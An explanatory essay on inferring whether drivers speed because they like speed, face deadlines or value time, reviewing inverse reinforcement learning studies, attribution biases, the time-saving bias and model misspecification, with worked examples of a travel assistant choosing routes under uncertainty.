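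Wessel's *No Need for Speed* reports a higher value of time for drivers on the German Autobahn, 20.71 euros an hour or 83 percent of the gross wage. These drivers responded more strongly to fuel prices where there was no speed limit. A related working paper from the University of Münster (corresponding author Specht) uses a cost function with terms for fuel, time and accidents but none for enjoyment. Any pleasure drivers take in an unrestricted road would therefore be counted in the estimated value of time, which might explain part of the difference from the Washington estimate.

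Using the Washington data, Watkins and Wolff find that the fastest drivers slow down less than proportionately when petrol becomes more expensive. These drivers may like speed, have deadlines or be richer, and we can't tell which from speeds and prices alone.

Inferring preferences is also harder because drivers act on the time they think they are saving. *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior* (Tscharaktschiew, 2016) examines what drivers lose by misjudging the time saved. If Driver C thought that going fast saved 20 minutes instead of 10, valuing each minute at 0.25 units would produce the same choice as the 0.5 we assumed.

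### How people explain each other's driving

People make this kind of inference every day, usually from a glimpse of another car. The psychologists Jones and Nisbett's long-standing hypothesis is that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's behaviour by their character. For example, a driver would explain their own speeding by being late for a meeting, but would think someone who overtook them was reckless.

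The evidence from driving is mixed. In the 1990s, Herzog filmed three driving situations for *Automobile driving as seen by the actor*, each from the positions of the driver, someone else involved and a passive observer. Viewers' explanations fitted the actor-observer hypothesis in two of the situations but not in the third. *The impact of visual perspective and anger on the actor-observer bias* (2007) showed people a simulated near collision in which a car swerved in front of a truck. Half of them saw it from the offending car and half from a car behind. The results supported the view that the bias arises partly from what people can see from their position. A following driver, for example, can see a car swerve but can't see whether its driver is late.

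*Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* describes an experiment in which 360 people read about a hypothetical accident. The researchers varied whether the circumstances were favourable and whether the reader or a stranger was driving. The circumstances affected how much people blamed the situation, but only when they imagined themselves driving.

An observer with this bias would struggle to work out why the driver goes fast. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.6 that the driver likes speed, and 0.2 for each alternative, would still put it at 0.59 after ten fast trips to meetings. Seeing the driver go slowly on a free day after the first trip would reduce the probability to 0.11, but only if the observer took into account that there was no meeting. An observer who ignored this would think that the driver was in a calmer mood.

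The division into character and circumstances is also too crude. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson contrast it with a theory that distinguishes several kinds of explanation, including the reasons people act on. "She wanted to be on time" is about the person because it describes what she wants, but it makes sense only if she had a deadline. The value C places on time is also as lasting a trait as A's liking for speed. So an observer who decides only that the cause lies in the driver has not yet chosen between A and C, and may not even have ruled out B.

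### Inferring values from other values

The observer may know things about the driver that have nothing to do with driving. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes inferring a person's values from their other known values as well as from their behaviour. The paper's example is Miriam, who doesn't want the flu and believes that a vaccine would help. We can infer from this that she values being vaccinated, even before she acts. If she gets the vaccine, we can also infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

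De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome as its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. If the only other thing at stake is being on time, the value of driving fast is

V(fast) = r(fast) + [P(on time | fast) − P(on time | slow)] × L.

Here r(fast) is the value of driving fast apart from its effect on arriving on time, including the downsides of fuel use and risk, and L is the loss from being late. The probabilities are the driver's own beliefs. On the recorded trip, B has r(fast) = −3 and L = 10, and believes that only driving fast will avoid being late, so V(fast) is 7. If the traffic were less predictable and driving fast raised the chance of being on time from 0.3 to 0.9, V(fast) would be −3 + 0.6 × 10 = 3. Driving fast is also worth 3 to A, so V(fast) alone would no longer distinguish the two drivers.

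Knowing more about L can help. Suppose that 70 percent of people who would speed to meet a deadline also send a message when they will be late for a phone call, compared with 35 percent of other fast drivers. Finding such messages would raise B's probability after one recorded trip from 0.35 to 0.52 without more driving data. The messages could also help predict how the driver might behave on an unrecorded trip, such as a train journey to catch a flight.

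This works less well for a liking for speed, because someone who values speed for its own sake doesn't derive that value from anything else. A love of rollercoasters might make a liking for speed more likely, but only as a statistical association, and Ju and colleagues found a modest association between sensation seeking and speed. The driver's other values mainly help an observer estimate how much punctuality or a shortage of time would explain the hurry. If those two things explain all of it, the observer has less reason to suppose that the driver also likes speed.

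De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL gets cases like Miriam's wrong by treating the vaccination itself as rewarding. This is a fair criticism of methods that attach the reward to whatever the person chose, but a method that models the consequences of actions can place the reward on staying healthy, or on arriving. De Font-Reaulx also says that reinforcement learning has the tools to represent such relations. The harder problem is dividing the reward between the action and its consequences when different divisions fit the data. The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test its proposal on people, so it doesn't show how accurately a system could make that division in practice.

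### Choosing a route when the answer stays uncertain

Suppose a travel assistant has seen one fast trip to a meeting and one fast trip on a free day. It assigns probabilities of 0.52 to A, 0.03 to B and 0.45 to C. On another free day, it can choose the free 25-minute train, the usual motorway at 120 km/h or the 90 km open route. For each driver, the table shows how many units each plan loses compared with that driver's best plan. Fuel and risk carry the same penalty for all three drivers, which makes their units comparable.

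| Plan | If the driver is A | If B | If C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long open route | 0 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 6.6 |
| Motorway at 120 km/h | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Free train | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

The most likely explanation is A, that the driver likes driving fast, and the long route is the best plan if A is true. But the long route has the highest average loss, because it would waste so much of the driver's time if C is true instead. The train is the best choice overall. If we leave out B, the train stays best until A's probability reaches about 0.65. The motorway is best between 0.65 and 0.86, and the long route is best above that.

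The assistant can usually do better by offering both the train and the long route and letting the driver choose. Each of the three drivers then gets their best plan or one just as good, and the assistant learns from the choice. If the assistant has to choose alone, first asking a question that settles the matter would save 2.4 units on average, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption bothers the driver less than that. The answer would also be useful on later trips. If the routes share their first few kilometres, the assistant can set off and ask before the routes split.

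Unlikely explanations matter when a mistake would be serious. Suppose the assistant is almost certain that the driver is A, but there is a 3 percent chance of a flight that isn't in the calendar. The driver would catch the flight by taking the motorway but miss it by taking the long route, losing 100 units. The long route is 1.5 units better for A than the motorway, but the risk of missing the flight lowers its expected value by 3 units. The assistant should therefore take the motorway, or ask whether the driver has to be somewhere by a particular time.

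A driver may also want something because of a mistaken belief. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who smokes only because they think it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them do what they want now or what they would want if they knew better. If a driver overestimates the time that speeding saves, the assistant can at least show the arrival time at each speed before the driver chooses. If the driver still wants to go fast to save ten minutes, that choice is better evidence of how much they value time than any earlier trip, because the assistant now knows how much time they expected to save.

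## What reward functions learned from recorded driving show

A travel assistant could infer what a driver wants from a reward function that researchers have already fitted to recorded driving. Many of these functions include a weight on speed. To tell whether a high weight means the driver likes speed, we need to know what else in the model could have explained the same driving and what the researchers knew about the trip.

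### Taxi routes with a known destination

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a reward function to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving around Pittsburgh, collected from 25 drivers over twelve weeks. They described each route by 22 features, including the miles on each type of road, the miles in each speed category and the number of turns. They used the same feature weights for all the drivers.

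The model represented each trip's destination as a place where the driver incurs no further penalties. It had no information about urgency, so it treated a trip with a passenger late for a flight the same as one with an hour to spare.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the weights on 7,403 other trips. On average, the predicted route matched 79 percent of the real one by distance, compared with 72 percent for a model that always chose the route with the shortest expected travel time. These trips had their own starting points and destinations, so the test involved changed circumstances, but not a known change of deadline. The better result suggests that either the drivers cared about more than time or the expected times were inaccurate.

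The weights can't show whether the drivers liked fast roads. In the model, a mile at 65 mph takes about 55 seconds on every trip, so the value drivers place on time adds a fixed amount to the cost of each interstate mile. A liking for fast roads subtracts a fixed amount, and the fitted weight contains only the total. Ziebart and colleagues report the costs in seconds, but this is a choice of unit and doesn't mean that the costs reflect only the value of time.

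The total does limit how strong a liking could be. In the taxi model, an extra mile of interstate still makes a route less attractive, so a typical driver wouldn't have gone out of their way for one, unlike Driver A, who takes the 90 km route. This is weak evidence, though, because the model included only reasonably good routes to the destination.

Ziebart and colleagues left time of day and weather to future work. They used Bayes' rule to infer an unknown destination from the first part of a route. An observer could infer urgency the same way, with one set of weights for hurried trips and another for ordinary ones, but would first need records of which trips were hurried.

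### Five seconds on a highway

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how people handle the car rather than which route they take, and learned a separate reward function for each driver. Their recordings cover 640 metres of US Highway 101 from 7:50 to 8:05 a.m., with each car in view for 50 to 70 seconds. Many of the drivers were probably on their way to work, but the researchers didn't know where any of them were going or when they had to be there.

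The method assumes that a driver considers about 30 possible paths for the next five seconds, with different speeds and lanes, and is more likely to choose a path the higher its reward. The reward is a weighted sum of the car's speed, its acceleration and jerkiness, how close other cars are, and how hard other drivers have to brake, with a fixed penalty for collisions. Huang and colleagues call the speed feature "travel efficiency" and intend it to reflect the wish to reach the destination as fast as possible.

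The feature would fit a liking for speed just as well as a wish to save time. Adding up a car's speed over five seconds gives the distance it covers. A car that averages 30 metres per second instead of 25 ends up 25 metres further on, and if it then continues at 25 metres per second, it arrives one second earlier. A driver who enjoys speed and a driver who wants to save that second would both value the extra distance, and the model has a single weight for both motives.

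The two drivers could rank all the candidate paths identically. If time is worth 0.5 units a minute, as it is to Driver C, then each extra kilometre covered in those five seconds is worth a third of a unit. A driver who got a third of a unit of pleasure from each extra kilometre would receive the same weight, as would a driver with a deadline whose shadow price was 0.5 units a minute.

Some scenes could still distinguish these drivers. If a driver can see a queue half a kilometre ahead, reaching it sooner saves no time, so speeding up would suggest that the driver likes speed. A model with a five-second horizon misses this difference because the queue is too far ahead to be included.

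Huang and colleagues tested the reward functions of 100 drivers. They divided each drive into 50 five-second scenes, fitted that driver's reward weights to 35 of them and used the weights to predict the other 15. The average error in the car's final position was 2.1 metres with individual reward functions, 2.7 metres with one reward function shared by all drivers and 5.0 metres with a model in which every car keeps its speed. The reward functions had an advantage over the constant-speed model because the researchers scored them on the best of three predictions, while the constant-speed model made only one.

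A bigger problem is that the scenes must overlap, since 50 scenes of five seconds add up to 250 seconds and no car was in view for much more than 70. Many of the test scenes therefore probably contain moments that the method had already used for fitting. The test shows that the weights describe one minute of a person's driving well, but it doesn't show whether they would describe how the same person drives on a Sunday. Huang and colleagues caution that a driver's weights may change over time and that their features can't represent everything that matters to a driver.

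### A game that pays everyone for speed

In a driving game, researchers can set the reward for speed. *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2024) used one to study impulsivity. The researchers told 47 students at Seoul National University, aged 18 to 33, to drive along a simulated highway as fast as possible without hitting other cars. Doubling the speed quadrupled the rate at which a student earned points. A student who crashed lost 200 points, and the round ended.

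The fuel lasted 60 seconds at any speed, so a student who just wanted to finish gained almost nothing by hurrying, much like the driver on the ferry road. A possible exception is that a round also ended once the student had overtaken every car, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which reanalyses the same students' data. The game therefore largely removed saving time as a reason to drive fast, but it added the score as another reason.

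Lee and colleagues used adversarial IRL to infer a reward function for each student. In this method, a simulated driver learns to imitate the student while a neural network learns to tell the two apart, and the reward function comes from what the network learns. The reward could depend on 11 features, such as the car's speed, its lane, and its distances to surrounding cars. The simulated drivers chose the same action as the student 64 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five possible actions. They predicted braking poorly.

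Lee and colleagues then compared the results with scores on the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, a questionnaire that measures impulsiveness but not sensation seeking, the trait that the Korean virtual reality study linked to speed. More impulsive students tended to earn fewer points in the game (a correlation of −0.46), but they didn't drive noticeably faster (a correlation of 0.08 with average speed).

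The inferred rewards differed more clearly. Impulsive students had higher inferred rewards for driving at top speed close behind another car, and for the moments shortly before changing lanes to overtake. A statistical model that used these rewards predicted the questionnaire scores with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 using ordinary measures such as points, speed and crashes.

The 0.72 is probably too high because Lee and colleagues tested the model on the same 47 students they had used to choose its predictors, keeping only rewards that correlated with the questionnaire. Some of these rewards came from a search through 121 combinations of speed and distance, four of which had correlations between 0.35 and 0.39. Chance alone could produce about two correlations that strong in a sample of this size. Testing the same rewards on a new group of students would show how much of the result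 replicates.

In the study, impulsivity had almost no correlation with either average speed or average distance to the car ahead. The more impulsive participants differed in how much reward the method assigned to being fast and close. *Driving Simulation and AI Deepen Insights into Impulsivity*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study, mistakes this inferred reward for behaviour and reports that these participants drove faster and closer to the car ahead.

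### What equal incentives can show

Because every student had the same instructions and the same scoring rule, the differences between them are easier to interpret than differences between drivers on a real road. Suppose student i's reward for driving fast is g + pᵢ, where g comes from the game and pᵢ is personal. Subtracting student j's reward gives

(g + pᵢ) − (g + pⱼ) = pᵢ − pⱼ,

so the game's contribution disappears. On a motorway, one driver may be faster than another because only one of them has a meeting. In the game, nobody has a meeting.

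The general level of speed is harder to interpret. If all 47 students drive fast, g + pᵢ is high on average, but the observer can't tell how much of that is g. The students may like speed, or they may just be following the researchers' instructions.

Even the personal part isn't necessarily a liking for speed. One student may care more about points than another, in which case g differs between them. A second may have quicker reactions and so follow closely with less risk. A third may not look far enough ahead to see the danger.

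The average of the students' inferred reward functions tended to fall as speed rose, even though the game rewarded speed. It was highest at speeds of 20 to 60, though the car could reach 120. Lee and colleagues attribute this to caution, because driving fast close to other cars leads to crashes. The inferred reward therefore seems to include some of the consequences of speed as well as its value in itself, so reading it as a dislike of speed could be misleading. Lee and colleagues leave open whether these are the rewards the students actually experienced, and suggest comparing them with brain activity.

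A simpler test would be a round in which speed earned no points, like a day when a driver has no time constraint. Students who still drove fast would be showing that they like speed, since it wouldn't raise their score.

### Mixtures of driving styles

Recordings from public roads usually include many people, and a single reward function fitted to all of them may not describe any of them. Suppose half the recorded trips come from Driver A, who nearly always drives fast on free days, and half from Driver B, who rarely does, and all the trips are on free days. Together they drive fast half the time, so a noisily rational model would infer a driver who is indifferent between fast and slow.

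Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a Delft University of Technology master's thesis with a defence date of 28 May 2026, describes this kind of result as an arbitrary average. Koev's solution is to let the designer choose which style to recover. The thesis divides the reward into an individual part and a social part, which measures the effect on other cars, and combines them as

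cos(α) × individual reward + sin(α) × social reward.

The designer sets the angle α, and the method pulls the inferred reward towards this target while still fitting the demonstrations.

This can separate a considerate driver from a pushy one, but not the three drivers of the worked example. Koev's individual reward combines a bonus for speed, a penalty for running out of time and a small penalty for every time step with rewards for progress and arrival. The first three correspond roughly to the motives of A, B and C, and changing α scales them by the same factor. Koev sets their sizes by hand and uses simulated drivers, so the results can't show what real drivers want.

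Another approach is to sort the recordings into groups and fit a reward function to each. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, did this with 270 real drives through two roundabouts. Their features were acceleration, jerk and the difference between the car's speed and a "desired" speed, which the researchers calculated from the curve of the road. With three groups, the average prediction error fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres. Estimating each drive's reward function from the 19 most similar drives reduced the error to 6.5 metres.

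Sun and colleagues then showed ten students simulated drives based on the three groups and asked whether the driver preferred to keep to the desired speed, preferred to avoid acceleration, or had no preference. The students' answers matched the groups well, but the options didn't include the driver being in a hurry.

The method also doesn't link drives by the same person, so it could put one driver's hurried and leisurely trips in different groups. A reader might then mistake differences between trips for differences between drivers.

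### A lasting trait or a hurried day

An observer needs several trips by the same person in different circumstances to find out whether a driving style belongs to that person. In *DriveDNA* (2026), a large dataset of everyday driving, the driving situation, the range of speeds and the vehicle explained 29 to 60 percent of the variation in simple measures of behaviour. After removing these influences, the researchers could still identify drivers at four times the rate expected by chance.

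Something specific to each driver therefore remains, but *DriveDNA* cautions that recognising drivers doesn't prove they have a driving style. Someone who rushes to a nine o'clock meeting every weekday might be easy to recognise by that rush.

Circumstances seem to matter much less in a driving simulator experiment, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), but the conditions it varied were the road layout, the share of automated trucks and the order of the drives, not a deadline. Stable differences between people accounted for 52 to 61 percent of the variation in the main driving measures, and the experimental conditions for only 2 to 10 percent. The share attributed to the person depends on how much the circumstances vary, so it might have been much smaller if half the drives had had a deadline.

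Giving everyone the same route removes one difference in circumstances. In *100 Drivers, 2200 km* (2024), 100 people drove a set route for an average of more than half an hour each and described their own driving styles. They were driving for researchers and probably weren't late for a meeting, so their speed is less likely to come from a deadline. It could still come from wanting to finish, or from habits learned at work. Of the 100 drivers, 38 were bus drivers, who may be used to driving to a timetable.

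A better study would add days without a deadline on the same route, to see whether a driver classed as "aggressive" on deadline days is still classed that way.

### Explaining one manoeuvre

In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025), Howard, Hawes and Kunze infer a driver's motives from a single decision, such as a lane change. They describe these motives with a reward profile, a set of weights for what mattered to the driver at that moment. Their recordings are overhead footage of highways, ramps and intersections, and don't include the purpose of the trip.

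For each decision, a simulation estimates what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. The method gives higher scores to simulated outcomes that more closely resemble what really happened, then finds the weights that best reproduce those scores. The weights apply to lane changes, the distance to the car ahead, a faster final speed, a slower final speed and the forces acting on the car, but not to arrival time. A driver who accelerates to reach a meeting and one who accelerates for fun would therefore get the same weights if they made the same manoeuvre in the same traffic.

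Howard and colleagues use these profiles to find out whether one car's action caused another's. They remove the first car's action from the simulation and check whether the second driver's best plan changes. In 115 highway scenes, each with two cars close together in the same lane, the method found up to 84 percent of the expected causal links. This tests whether the method can identify what a driver reacted to, not why the driver wanted to go fast.

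Howard and colleagues warn that when the profile leaves out something the driver cares about, other measures may act as proxies for it. For the fast driver, a wish for a higher final speed would stand in for the deadline. The explanation "the driver overtook because they wanted to go faster" would fit the recorded scene, but the simulation doesn't include the meeting, so it couldn't show what would happen if someone cancelled it.

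*Predicting Time Pressure of Powered Two-Wheeler Riders for Proactive Safety Interventions* (2026) aims to predict when riders are under time pressure, so that a safety system can respond. The paper lists higher speeds and shorter gaps among the effects of time pressure, but a detector that relied only on these would also flag Driver A. With more specific signs, such as glances at the clock, an observer could estimate how much of a driver's speed is due to time pressure before fitting a weight for how much the driver likes speed.

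### Checking a claim that a driver likes speed

When a study or a product claims that a driver prefers speed, these questions help to judge the claim:

- Does the model have separate terms for speed, travel time and lateness? If it has only a speed term, the weight may combine all three motives.
- Did the researchers know when the driver had to arrive? Knowing the destination isn't enough.
- Did the driver ever go fast when it saved no time and earned no other reward? This is the most direct evidence of a liking for speed.
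- Did the test change the deadline, or what the driver could gain by going fast? Predicting other moments of the same drive doesn't test the motive.
- Do the recordings follow the same person over several days, including days with nothing to hurry for?
- Is the claim that one driver likes speed more than another, or that a driver likes speed at all? Equal incentives help with the first claim, but the second requires removing the other reasons to go fast.

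## How a wrong model of the driver misleads

The best test of whether a driver likes speed is a trip on which speed brings no other benefit, but an observer can still misread the result. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer may be wrong about a person's abilities, knowledge, or long-term plans. A model with such a mistake is misspecified. Watching the driver on another road can reduce the ambiguity if the model is correct, but may just make the observer more confident of the wrong explanation if it is misspecified.

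### What the driver can do, knows and plans

Suppose the observer watches Driver B, who hurries only for a deadline, on a free day. B is in the left lane, where everyone is driving at 120 km/h, and lorries fill the lane to the right. B would rather slow down but can't do so safely. The observer thinks B could have driven at 90 km/h and counts this as a fast trip on a free day. If the observer has already seen one fast trip to a meeting, B's probability falls from 0.35 to 0.03 and A's rises from 0.34 to 0.52. Neither should change, because all three drivers would have driven at 120 km/h in that lane.

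Steinhardt and Evans also ask what counts as an action. In their example, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex, and it is unclear whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values. The same question applies to a driver who accelerates to get clear of a swerving lorry. Software that records every press of the accelerator as a choice treats this one as evidence of what the driver values.

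The dashboard clock that runs fifteen minutes fast can spoil a different test. B has 45 minutes until the meeting and the slow drive takes 40, so B should slow down. But by the dashboard clock B has only 30 minutes, so B hurries, and an observer who assumes that B knows the correct time concludes that the driver is not B. Watching B on a free day would have given the right answer, since B would have had nothing to be late for. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case in which someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes they knew this infers that they wanted a walk.

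Long-term plans are harder to check because the recording may not include the reason for the hurry. For example, a driver with an empty calendar speeds to a garden centre on a Sunday morning because they have to be home by two to take their daughter to a match. The recording ends as they leave the garden centre, so the observer assumes they have the day free.

Most data make such plans hard to see. Steinhardt and Evans point out that snapshots of many people are much more common than long records of one person, and that it is hard to infer from them what any individual did. Suppose a roadside camera finds that 60 percent of cars go fast on weekdays and 50 percent on Sundays, and that the same people drive on both. The totals would be the same whether 10 percent of drivers slow down on Sundays, or 30 percent slow down and another 20 percent speed up. In the second case, many more people have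 deadlines than the totals suggest.

Observing one person over time helps, but the data may leave out the same kind of event every time. A car records the drive but not the meeting the driver is going to. Similarly, an internet company can see a student reading course notes most evenings but probably never sees the exam.

### Ninety-nine commutes and a Sunday

In a driving version of Steinhardt and Evans's example of 99 dull days before a goal, someone hurries on 99 commutes and drives slowly on one free Sunday.

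Suppose the observer compares explanations by the probability they give to all 100 trips. If the driver is A, with a margin of 3 units, each fast commute has a probability of 0.953 and the slow Sunday trip 0.047. If the driver is B, with a margin of 7 units, each commute has a probability of 0.999 and the Sunday trip 0.953, so the deadline is by far the better explanation. Now suppose the observer has the right motive but underestimates its strength, thinking that B loses 5 units by being late instead of 10. The probability of each fast commute drops to 0.88. This difference compounds over 99 commutes, so the 100 trips become more than 100 times as probable under a liking for speed as under the deadline, even though a liking for speed predicts the Sunday trip badly.

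Estimating the strength of both motives from the recordings would correct this mistake. The deadline would then be more than 200 times as probable. Other mistakes about how B plans could mislead the observer in the same way, and the observer may not know which ones to look for.

Steinhardt and Evans doubt that finer detail will always favour the right explanation, even though B should hurry more on mornings when B is running later. Their reason is that language models built on grammar have performed poorly. They suggest that grammatical structure helps only in uncommon sentences, so getting those right hardly improves the overall score. Drives on a commuter's free Sundays are also uncommon, so predicting them correctly may hardly improve a driver model's score.

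Steinhardt and Evans suggest paying special attention to predictions closely tied to the reward function. Here those are the predictions about Sunday, and the Sunday evidence alone favours a deadline over a liking for speed by 20 to 1. Steinhardt and Evans note that a system which infers that someone enjoys dull tasks will expect them to carry on after a short cut to the goal appears. Similarly, an observer who goes by the overall score and concludes that the commuter likes speed will wrongly expect the racing to continue after the office introduces flexible hours.

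### Leaving at the last minute

People who care about a deadline often put off preparing for it, which can look like not caring. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work is worth −1 to her, and finishing by the deadline is worth R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The observer has to infer R. A perfectly consistent planner would do the task on the first day or not at all, because waiting gains nothing, but Alice waits until the ninth day.

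The first model assumed that Alice plans consistently apart from random mistakes. After Alice had waited six days, the model gave a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that the task wasn't worth the work to her. When she finished on the last day, the model could explain the whole sequence only as randomness, and its estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value.

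The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward or cost at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full size, where k measures how strongly the person discounts. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal. A hyperbolic discounter always finds tomorrow's work less unpleasant than today's, so Alice can care a lot about the paper and still put it off. The second model never became confident that she didn't care.

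B, who has a nine o'clock meeting, can do the same thing every morning. Suppose that leaving ten minutes earlier loses B 1 unit of sleep but allows a slow drive that avoids the 3 units of fuel and risk. If B planned consistently, with the same noise as before, B would leave late on only 12 percent of mornings. A drives fast whenever A leaves, so A gains nothing by leaving early and would leave late on 73 percent. Under this assumption about B, each late departure multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 6.

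But if a driver lying in bed treats hurrying later as less than a third as bad as it will actually be, they will prefer to stay there. This driver has B's deadline and no liking for speed, yet the observer gains more evidence for A every morning.

### Misjudging the time that speed saves

Over a distance of D kilometres, going from v₁ to v₂ kilometres per hour saves

60D(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) minutes.

Over 60 km, going from 120 to 130 km/h saves 2.3 minutes, while going from 40 to 50 saves 18. Most people underestimate this difference. Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, describe experiments from 1970 in which people's estimates were roughly proportional to

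D(v₂ − v₁)/v₂.

This formula puts too little weight on the starting speed. To see the size of the error, take someone whose estimates follow the formula and are correct when the starting speed is 60 km/h.

| Change of speed over 60 km | Minutes saved | Minutes this person expects to save |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 km/h | 18 | 12 |
| 90 to 120 km/h | 10 | 15 |
| 120 to 130 km/h | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The same rule affects choices between roads. Svenson (2008), in *Decisions among time saving options*, found that people preferred a plan that raised the average speed from 70 to 110 km/h to one that raised it from 30 to 40 km/h, even though over 10 km the first plan saves about 3 minutes and the second saves 5.

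On the motorway, this bias can look like a liking for speed. Consider a driver who values time at 0.25 units a minute and is indifferent to speed. Driving at 120 saves ten minutes, worth 2.5 units, which is less than the 3 units of fuel and risk. But the driver expects to save 15 minutes, worth 3.75 units, and so drives fast even on a free day. The observer has also seen the driver refuse to pay 2.75 units for an express train that the timetable shows arriving ten minutes earlier. The free day rules out a deadline, and the refusal seems to rule out valuing time enough to justify the speed. The only explanation left on the observer's list is a liking for speed, which this driver doesn't have.

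A driver who needs to save a fixed amount of time makes the opposite mistake at high speeds. Eriksson and colleagues had 12 people drive a simulated country road at a set speed, then again at whatever speed they thought would save exactly three minutes. Starting from 100 km/h, they needed to average 121 km/h but averaged 114, so they saved 2.2 minutes. Starting from 30 km/h, they needed to average 36 km/h but averaged 46, so they saved 6.1 minutes. In both cases they believed they had saved a little over three minutes.

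At motorway speeds, the bias therefore makes C, who weighs each minute against its cost, drive too fast, but it makes B drive too slowly and arrive late despite being able to go faster, as if B hardly minded being late. In slow traffic, it makes B drive faster than the deadline requires, which an observer could attribute to a liking for speed.

The experiment was small, and its drivers were following instructions rather than trying to get somewhere. The researchers also replaced one man who drove as fast as he could both times because they thought he had misunderstood the task, though Driver A might have driven the same way.

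Larger questionnaire studies found similar results for slow traffic. Peer (2010), in *Speeding and the time-saving bias*, asked drivers to imagine speeding up from a low speed to arrive on time. Those with a stronger bias chose notably higher speeds and went over the limit more often. In *The time saving bias speed choices and driving behavior* (2011), the bias was a better predictor of the speed drivers thought they needed than their age, income or speeding record. Experience seems to reduce the bias somewhat. Peer and Solomon (2012), in *Professionally biased*, questioned taxi drivers and other drivers during real city journeys. Both groups misjudged the time they could save, but the taxi drivers' errors were smaller.

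### Short-sighted and inattentive drivers

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much damage it does to treat a systematic error as random noise. They used simulated people because nobody could check whether a reward function inferred from real people was right. They gave the simulated people biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and then tried to infer what each one wanted.

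When the observer assumed ordinary noisy rationality instead of the real bias, the inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person in a maze heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is further ahead than they plan. An observer who assumes that the person considered both rewards concludes that the far one can't be much better.

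The same error undermines the test of whether a driver speeds up towards a visible queue. A driver with a deadline might also do this if they don't plan far enough ahead to take the queue into account.

A bias that the observer models correctly can be useful, though. In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, a driver wants to merge between two slower cars while staying close to a target speed. The observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on that speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their weight, so watching them revealed almost nothing about it. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. Watching the three-step planners typically raised the probability the observer gave to the true weight from one in four to about one in two.

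That result required the observer to know exactly how far ahead the driver planned. In the simpler simulated problems, a rough idea of the planner's bias was often enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. The observer could assume the right kind of bias but the wrong degree, or even the wrong form of short-sightedness.

Drivers also overlook things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. The driver chooses which objects to consider by weighing how much they would improve the plan against the effort of attending to them. Habit also affects this choice, so someone used to driving in North Dakota may look out for ice that someone from southern California may ignore.

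On the simulated road, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. Driving on ice loses no points in itself, but it makes the car slip sideways 40 percent of the time. A fully attentive driver avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crosses the first patch and avoids the second, while one with a strong habit crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

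Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether standard IRL could explain an inattentive driver's behavior as a preference for driving on ice. They allowed a bonus for ice and fitted its size, the randomness and the discount factor to 100 trips. The fitted driver still matched the real one poorly. It was more erratic, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mainly crossed one of two patches that the real driver had crossed about equally often.

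A poor fit at least shows the observer that the model is missing something, but a wrong model of the fast driver may fit well. Someone who never notices the speed-limit signs can make exactly the same choices on the recorded road as someone who notices them and doesn't mind a fine.

Inferring attention directly worked well in simulation. In ten real traffic scenes from a dataset published by the self-driving company Waymo, the method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. On the simulated road, a habit of ignoring parked cars was harder to detect, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers watch for them anyway. The method also assumes the observer already knows the reward function, so it can't yet tell an inattentive driver from one who likes speed. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring attention and the reward function together,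 and testing on real people, to later work.

### How much error an inference can bear

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred reward function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive mathematical conditions for exactly how far a person may depart from the standard models of behaviour before the inference goes wrong. They regard misspecification as manageable if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward function, and perhaps insurmountable otherwise.

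Some errors are harmless because they only change the unit of reward. For example, if the observer infers all the rewards from how often the driver goes fast, and assumes twice as much noise as there really is, every reward comes out twice as large. This error matters if the observer has fixed the unit in some other way. If the observer already knows that fuel and risk come to 3 units on a fast trip, doubling A's margin from 3 units to 6 raises the estimate of A's liking for speed from 6 units a trip to 9.

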